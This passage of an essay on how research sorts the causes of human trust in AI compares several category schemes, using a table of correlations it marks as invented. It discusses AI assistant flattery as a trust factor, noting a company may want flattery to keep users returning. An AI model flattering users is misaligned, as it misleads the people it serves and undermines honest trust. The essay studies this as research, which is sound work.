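Only accuracy and skill at prompting clearly fit in one place. Flattery could fit in more than one place within the machine category, and the other five features could each fit in more than one category.

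Moving just one of them can change the ranking. Here are some invented correlations with trust:

| Category | Features in their most natural place | Average | Average if the maker's reputation moves to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Accuracy .40, tone .20, memory .20, flattery .20, maker's reputation .50 | .30 | .25 |
| Environment | Expressed uncertainty .10, friend's recommendation .40 | .25 | .33 |
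| Human | Skill at prompting .20 | .20 | .20 |

The machine category ranks first in one version and the environment category in the other, although every feature has the same effect in both. Moving a weak feature can also change the order. If expressed uncertainty moves to the machine category instead, the machine average falls to .27 and the environment average rises to .40.

Each of the five features can go in either of two categories, which gives 32 ways to sort them. With these correlations, the machine ranks first in 17 of them and the environment in 15, so two careful teams could easily publish opposite rankings from the same data.

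Hancock's own teams have moved features between categories. In 2011 they counted a robot's proximity as an attribute of the robot, but in 2023 they counted proximity between people as context. They placed culture under the environment in 2011, but mostly under the trustor in the 2023 results. Adaptability was an attribute in 2011, but the 2023 paper describes it as a measure of performance. Each choice is defensible, but together they make the categories for people and robots harder to compare.

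### Three rival schemes

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust between people divides trustworthiness into three parts. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe ability as having the skills for the task, benevolence as having good intentions that aren't purely selfish, and integrity as being honest and consistent.

Lee and See designed their 2004 scheme for automation. In it, performance is what the system does, process is how well its way of working suits the user's goals, and purpose is why its designers built it.

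Yu groups the causes of trust in AI by whether they concern the AI, the human, the task or the context. The first three categories follow from the idea that one party trusts another to do a particular thing. Context covers everything else, such as an organization's culture or other people's opinions.

| Feature | Ability, benevolence, integrity | Performance, process, purpose | Yu's four categories |
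|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ability | Performance | AI |
| Expressed uncertainty | Integrity or ability | Process | AI |
| Tone | Benevolence | no clear place | AI |
| Memory of the user | Ability or benevolence | Process or purpose | AI |
| Flattery | Benevolence or integrity | Purpose | AI |
| The maker's reputation | any of the three | Performance or purpose | AI or context |
| A friend's recommendation | any of the three | any of the three | Context |
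| The user's skill at prompting | no place | no place | Human |

Yu's scheme is the easiest to apply, with only one doubtful feature. It avoids most of the problems of the 2011 scheme by counting the quality of information and interaction as part of the AI. But this makes the AI category very broad, so an average across it would combine accuracy with flattery.

None of the eight features belongs to the task, so this exercise doesn't test Yu's main change, which is to separate the task from the context. Yu's results do support that change. A task's complexity, risk and uncertainty have almost no correlation with trust (.04, .03 and .00), while social influence has a correlation of .57, and a single category would hide this difference. But Yu's scheme doubtfully treats whether a human or an AI performs the task as a feature of the task, when it could equally describe the trustee.

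The categories in Mayer's scheme are beliefs about the trustee, and one feature can affect several beliefs, so the scheme does worst if each feature must have one place. Flattery might make an assistant seem kinder at first, then less honest once the user notices it. If so, flattery should increase trust in a short experiment and reduce it over a longer period, at least among users who notice. Researchers could test this prediction, which does not follow from sorting flattery under "machine".

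Perceived ability seems to matter about as much for trust in AI as for trust in people, while perceived benevolence and integrity seem to matter much less. In a 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues, which the 2023 paper cites, the correlations with trust in other people were .67 for ability, .63 for benevolence and .67 for integrity. Yu's figures for AI are .70, .27 and .20.

Averaging the three beliefs would hide this pattern, because a reader could infer only that beliefs about the trustee matter less when it is a machine (the averages are .66 for people and .39 for AI). The comparison has the usual weaknesses of comparing separate meta-analyses. Benevolence and integrity may also matter more for newer assistants that people confide in.

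Some evidence suggests that the relative importance of performance and morality varies between machines. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in general algorithms and automated vehicles better than it predicted trust in robots and chatbots. They also cite a preprint on 20 AI systems, in which trust was more closely related to performance for systems such as Google Maps and to morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones. People can worry about whom a drone will kill without talking to it, so conversation can't be the only reason that morality matters.

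A common objection to Mayer's scheme is that software has no intentions and so can't be benevolent. Some philosophers go further and argue that people can only rely on AI, not trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that whether AI deserves to be treated as a social agent is a separate question from whether people treat it as one. Lee and See's "purpose" largely avoids the objection because it refers to the designers' intentions. Attributing an AI's flattery to those intentions may even be more accurate, since a company may want its users to keep coming back.

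### The case for keeping the original three

The strongest reason to keep the 2011 categories is that they cover the whole situation. Mayer's three beliefs and Lee and See's three kinds of information describe only the trustee, so they leave out a user's skill at prompting. An employer who considered only the trustee might keep replacing an assistant that employees distrust, when training the employees for a day would have helped more.

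The categories also correspond roughly to the people who can change each kind of cause. Designers can change the machine, teachers and employers can train its users, and managers can change the task or the team. Hancock and colleagues stress the manager's role in trust between people, since a manager can change who works together more easily than they can change anyone's personality.

The field also has no standard scheme to replace these categories. Aquilino and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that measured trust in AI with questionnaires. Of these, 13 started from Mayer's definition of trust, only two used Lee and See's three-part framework, and 13 gave no clear definition. A new set of categories would make the results harder to compare with the earlier meta-analyses, and researchers might not use it any more consistently.

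Most of the problems come from averaging within the categories, so researchers can keep the categories but publish the effect of each feature separately. When a feature could belong to more than one category, they can also record the second option and check whether the ranking stays the same when the feature is moved there. In the invented example, they would report that the machine category ranked first in only 17 of 32 versions. They could also label each machine feature by the belief it affects (ability, benevolence or integrity), and then test whether people's trust in a chatbot is more like their trust in a colleague or in an alarm.
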